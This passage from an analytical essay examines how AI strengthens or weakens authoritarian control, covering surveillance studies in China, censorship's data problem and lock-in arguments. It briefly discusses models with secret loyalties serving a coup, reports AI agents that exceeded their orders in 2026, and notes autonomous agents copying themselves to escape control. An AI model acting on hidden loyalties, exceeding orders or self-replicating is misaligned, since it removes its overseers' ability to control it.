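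External auditors could help if companies gave them enough access to look for secret loyalties, but none of the milestones that CNA reports mentions secret loyalties. The milestones concern models that behave unexpectedly, while a coup might use models that do exactly what an executive tells them. Because the accord is voluntary, a company can also leave it when its leader has the most to hide. The accord places its duties on companies, although nonplus estimates that most of the danger involves a head of government.

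## AI for surveillance and selective punishment

Many police forces already use AI to find people, while human officers make the arrests. In theory, such systems could strengthen a ruling group's threats by identifying offenders, alerting the police before a crowd grows, making people feel watched, and keeping them from learning how many others are discontented.

### Finding opponents in Chinese counties

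In the tax example, the threat failed unless the group could identify more than one in five disobedient subjects. Better identification can therefore make a threat work without extra enforcers.

Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that surveillance also changes how a dictator treats people who pose little danger to him. A dictator wants to stop radicals from organising moderates. If he can't tell the two apart, his best option is to spend money on welfare and other benefits for everyone, which keeps moderates from joining the radicals. Once he can identify the radicals through surveillance, it is cheaper to arrest them, so he can spend less on everyone else.

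Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on the police blacklist bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted his local police, who sent officers to stop him. Xu infers that about 40 prefectures finished the first phase by 2005 and roughly 280 finished later. In a second phase, about 660 counties and city districts tried out networks of street cameras. He compared how places with a completed system changed with how other places changed:

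| Outcome | Difference linked to surveillance |
|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 3.6 to 11.6% higher |
| Political prisoners | About 0.1 more per county each year (the average was 0.13) |
| Welfare spending | About 31 million yuan lower per county each year |
| Spending on agriculture | About 10 million yuan lower per county each year |
| Hospital beds | 2.4% fewer |

Welfare spending still rose in counties under surveillance, but more slowly than elsewhere. Xu found no clear effect on education spending or on the number of welfare centres.

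These results fit Xu's theory, but they don't show that surveillance made anyone more obedient. Xu measured arrests and budgets, not protests, and a threat that worked perfectly would have led to no arrests. Jailing organisers also removes them, so it can prevent a protest even if it frightens nobody. Both measures of repression are imperfect, because security budgets also pay for ordinary policing and human rights groups don't hear of every political prisoner.

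By 2017, police in the counties with the new cameras were arresting no more activists than police in other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have jailed most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide. The remaining opponents may also have been too frightened to act, which would be the best result for the government and the hardest to detect.

### Good cameras and bad rules

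A surveillance system can record people accurately and still pick out the wrong ones. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems, including the one police use against the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang, in western China. The Xinjiang system gathers medical records, phone data, locations and face images, but simple rules determine whom the police detain. The signs of guilt have included emotions and changes in facial expression.

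Obedience doesn't protect people if the police may detain them for looking nervous. Detaining people because they are Uyghurs is indiscriminate by Kalyvas's definition, however much the police know about each of them. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend et al., 2025) lists "black-box inference" among the features that these systems share, meaning that nobody can see why the system reached its conclusion. That may suit a ruler who wants to avoid questions, but people can't work out how to comply if they don't know which behavior leads to punishment.

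Even a well-designed surveillance system makes mistakes, and its operators have to choose which kind to accept. The political scientists L. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that this choice is a dilemma for dictators. If the system flags people on weak evidence, the police punish many innocent people and provoke a backlash, but if it flags people only on strong evidence, it misses real threats.

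Suppose 1,000 people in a population of a million are organising a revolt, and the police can make 1,000 arrests. If the system flags more people than that, the police choose among them at random:

| Setting | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | An organiser's chance of arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Strict | 500 | About 500 | 50% |

The sensitive setting flags more organisers but deters them less, because the police waste most of their arrests on other people. However, if a computer can carry out the punishment, for example by refusing to sell people train tickets, the group can punish everyone the system flags, and an organiser's risk rises to 90 per cent. Other people still have only a 1 per cent risk, so obeying remains much safer than organising, but nearly 10,000 innocent people have a new grievance.

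Anastasopoulos and Lian predict that rulers will repeatedly tighten control until it causes too much anger and then abruptly loosen it, and they give China as an example. Better AI would reduce both kinds of error, which should make the dilemma milder, but it won't disappear while the organisers look much like everyone else.

### Fewer protests in protest weather

AI could also help the police react while a crowd is still small enough to deter. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI can reduce unrest, though it can't show how much of the effect comes from faster policing. The study combines news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang ordered a facial-recognition system that had to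 cover at least 30 million people.

Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of the technology in the next quarter. Purchases barely rose before unrest, which suggests that officials were responding to it more than anticipating it.

The technology's effect is hard to measure because the places that own the most of it also have the most unrest. The researchers therefore used weather, which affects how likely protests are and which a prefecture can't choose. A computer procedure searched 18 weather measurements for combinations that predicted unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers then tested whether such weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

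Where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, the effect of favourable weather on protests was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, it was smaller by more than half. Cameras alone had no such effect. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, banks and schools made no clear difference either, so the general wealth or competence of places that buy AI probably doesn't explain the result.

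The weather was random, but cities chose whether to buy facial recognition, and one that bought it after a riot may also have changed its policing in other ways that the researchers couldn't see. However, they found that past unrest by itself did not weaken the effect of weather, and that accounting for police hiring hardly changed the result. The estimate for facial recognition alone is only moderately precise, and is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in two of its four versions. In average weather, places with both more AI and more cameras had somewhat more unrest, perhaps because they had bought them in response to unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

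They also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Firms that sold AI to the police after unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control its own people may therefore also improve the AI that other governments can buy.

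Police can use facial recognition to arrest people before a protest begins. Moscow introduced a system called Sfera as a way to pay metro fares by facial recognition. According to Sania and colleagues, by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters reported that police arrested them shortly before big holidays, when no protest had begun.

All this evidence concerns older technology. Xu's data end in 2017 and those of Beraja and colleagues in 2020, before governments could use large language models to read millions of messages. Sania and colleagues describe the workings of systems used more recently, but don't measure whether those systems make people obey more. They also conclude that harm doesn't depend on very capable models, since a crude rule attached to a large database was enough in Xinjiang.

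### The camera at the factory gate

A camera may deter people even if nobody is watching the footage. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that pervasive monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules by leading them to control themselves and watch one another, but that the effect fades as people get used to the cameras and learn the actual risk of disobeying.

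Suppose a worker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody watches the new camera at the factory gate. If somebody does, half of all offences lead to punishment, so his risk of punishment is 25 per cent. He would lose 20 by obeying and 100 if punished. His expected loss from breaking the rule is therefore 25, so he obeys. Then he sees three colleagues break the rule without being punished. He should now put the chance that somebody is watching at about 11 per cent and his own risk below 6 per cent, so he stops obeying. The group therefore has to punish someone from time to time to keep people afraid.

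Surveillance may affect political activity differently from obedience to everyday rules, because the penalties are greater and people see fewer examples of them. Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) summarises research in which Xu compared digital surveillance with surveillance by people and found that both deterred political participation. He supported this result with a national survey and a study of the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin port explosion. Xu expects digital surveillance to spread without much resistance because it intrudes less on people's lives than informers do.

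Whether people resist surveillance may depend on whether they know its purpose. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) asked more than 2,000 people in China about four increasingly intrusive kinds of digital control, starting with cameras in public places. They told some participants that the state meant to use the technology for control. Chen and Zhan argue that people weigh the benefits of each measure against its risks, so they may accept cameras that catch thieves but still object to something more intrusive.

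A ruler who lets people know he reads their messages deters them more, but they also become more careful, so he learns less about what they think. Xu suggests that rulers will publicise a few cases as a warning and keep the rest secret, because a long list of arrested dissidents would show everyone how many dissidents there are.

### What a censor can learn from silence

Censorship could stop a protest by keeping discontented people from finding one another. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that China's AI systems scan text, photographs and video in real time and can block sensitive material before it spreads, whereas censors used to delete it afterwards. If each complaint disappears before others read it, even widespread discontent with a government may never become common knowledge.

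A censor's AI learns from what people write, so it learns less when people are afraid to write what they think. Suppose half the population opposes the government. When speech is fairly free, 80 per cent of opponents and 10 per cent of supporters criticise it online, so a person who stays silent has only an 18 per cent chance of being an opponent. After a crackdown, 5 per cent of opponents and 1 per cent of supporters still criticise it. A silent person now has a 49 per cent chance of being an opponent, so the government learns almost nothing from their silence.

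The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), he tested it with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and a model that a Chinese company used to score posts for political sensitivity. His abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reprints, reports that AI censored less accurately when there had been more censorship and repression before. Accuracy fell most in a crisis, when people suddenly said what they really thought.

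This is a serious weakness, because a ruler most needs the system to work during a crisis. But his censors can also train it on text from countries where people speak freely. Yang found that uncensored Twitter posts improved the model, and in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* he and a co-author warn that data from democracies help repressive AI. Newer language models were trained on enormous amounts of foreign text, so they may depend less on local posts. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang doubts that more data or computing power would be enough, but his experiment doesn't settle how well the newer models would do.

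His argument also applies much better to people's opinions than to their movements. A dissident can easily praise the president online, but to mislead a face-recognition system about where he goes, he has to stay away from the people he wants to meet, which is much of what the ruler wanted. A group that only wants people to pay their taxes and stay out of the square doesn't need to know what they think, at least until many of them stop being afraid at once.

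### AI for the people who want to organise

Technology can also help subjects find one another. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied the Russian protests that followed the disputed election of December 2011. The founder of VK, Russia's largest social network, had first invited fellow students at his university, so VK spread early to their home towns. Using these chance differences in early adoption, the researchers estimated that 10 per cent more VK users in a city led to about 19 per cent more protesters. They think VK raised turnout by making protests easier to coordinate, since it did not seem to make people more critical of the government.

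AI could make organising easier still. A group without an experienced organiser could ask a model to plan a strike, translate its leaflets into a minority language, or rewrite them so the police can't recognise the author's style. Software could collect pledges to march and release the names only after ten thousand people had signed.

A ruler can use the same tools against organisers. If AI can invent thousands of convincing supporters, nobody can be sure that ten thousand signatures come from ten thousand people. Police can use AI to pose as dissidents and trap real ones. When an organiser uses a model that runs on a company's computers, he leaves a record of everything he asks, although he can avoid this by running a model on his own machine.

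The history of social media is a reason for caution. Feldstein's *How Dictators' Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices* contrasts early hopes for "liberation technology" with autocrats' later use of targeted surveillance, internet blocking and disinformation. VK, the Russian social network, later came under owners close to the Kremlin. Citizens may benefit from a new tool for a few years before their government learns to use it, but that can be long enough to remove the government.

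### Software that cannot go to prison

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, a work of legal theory, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Veitch says such states control people mainly through punishment and loyalty, and neither works on an AI agent. It has no body to imprison, it can copy itself or move across a border, and it can only imitate devotion to the party. AI could also put many citizens out of work, leaving the government with more discontented people to control.

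This is a good reason for a ruler to worry about giving AI agents broad powers, but a weaker objection to surveillance. A program that compares faces doesn't have to be loyal, and its owner can replace it if it works badly. Veitch offers no data on how often governments lose control of such systems. A ruler could also use simple programs to watch his subjects while keeping autonomous agents away from his police.

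The OpenAI agents that exceeded their orders in 2026 make his warning more plausible than when he wrote it. But a state endangered by its machines may be no easier for its subjects to remove. Unemployed people may be angrier than before, but they can no longer threaten to strike, and they would still have to organize under the same cameras.

### Four ways a dictatorship can end

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) whether a government that tried to control every part of life could last for a thousand years. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last nearly that long, but he thought popular revolt was rarely the reason. Nazi Germany lost a war, while Stalin and Mao died and left successors who relaxed their rule. Four things would have to be absent for such a government to last indefinitely:

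| Danger to the ruler | How surveillance could reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A successful revolt | Police find organisers and stop small crowds | A crowd that forms too fast, or is too large to punish |
| A split in the elite | The ruler can follow officers' calls and meetings | The people who run the surveillance could turn it on him |
| A succession crisis | He can watch possible heirs while he lives | He still dies |
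| An outside rival | He can look for spies | Foreign armies, and evidence that people live better elsewhere |

Surveillance helps a ruler most against popular revolt, but insiders bring down more dictators than crowds do. It could also help against insiders, since officers have to talk to one another to plan a coup. However, a secret police chief who can see everyone's messages is more dangerous to his colleagues than the Soviet security chief Lavrentiy Beria was in 1953. A ruler could try to run the system without such a chief, but it would still matter who controls the machines.

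Suppose each of the four dangers has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending a government in any year. The government then has an even chance of lasting about 35 years. If surveillance made revolt impossible and changed nothing else, the government would have an even chance of lasting about 46 years. To last for ever, it would have to remove all four dangers almost completely, because even a total risk of 1 per cent a year leaves only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

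Caplan thought that medicine might one day postpone the succession problem by extending a dictator's life. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI as capable as people could preserve an exact record of a ruler's aims and enforce them even after his death. Copies in many places could check one another for errors, so the aims would not drift as they do when one human generation replaces another. They think such institutions could last for millions of years if nothing outside interfered.

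Most of that stability comes from AI that governs, and very little from surveillance. Such AI must reliably pursue the goals people give it, which developers could not yet guarantee in 2026. The ruler must also choose aims that will still make sense in circumstances he can't foresee, or trust the AI to interpret them.

Domestic surveillance has the least effect on foreign rivals, which Caplan thought were the most important danger to a totalitarian regime. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remained. These numbers are guesses, but they show how much of his fear depended on a single world government.

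Such a government would have no foreign army to fear, and its subjects would have no freer country to envy. Its censors would also have nowhere to collect honest opinions. If Yang is right, the government would become worse at judging what its subjects think, though it could still track their movements with cameras.
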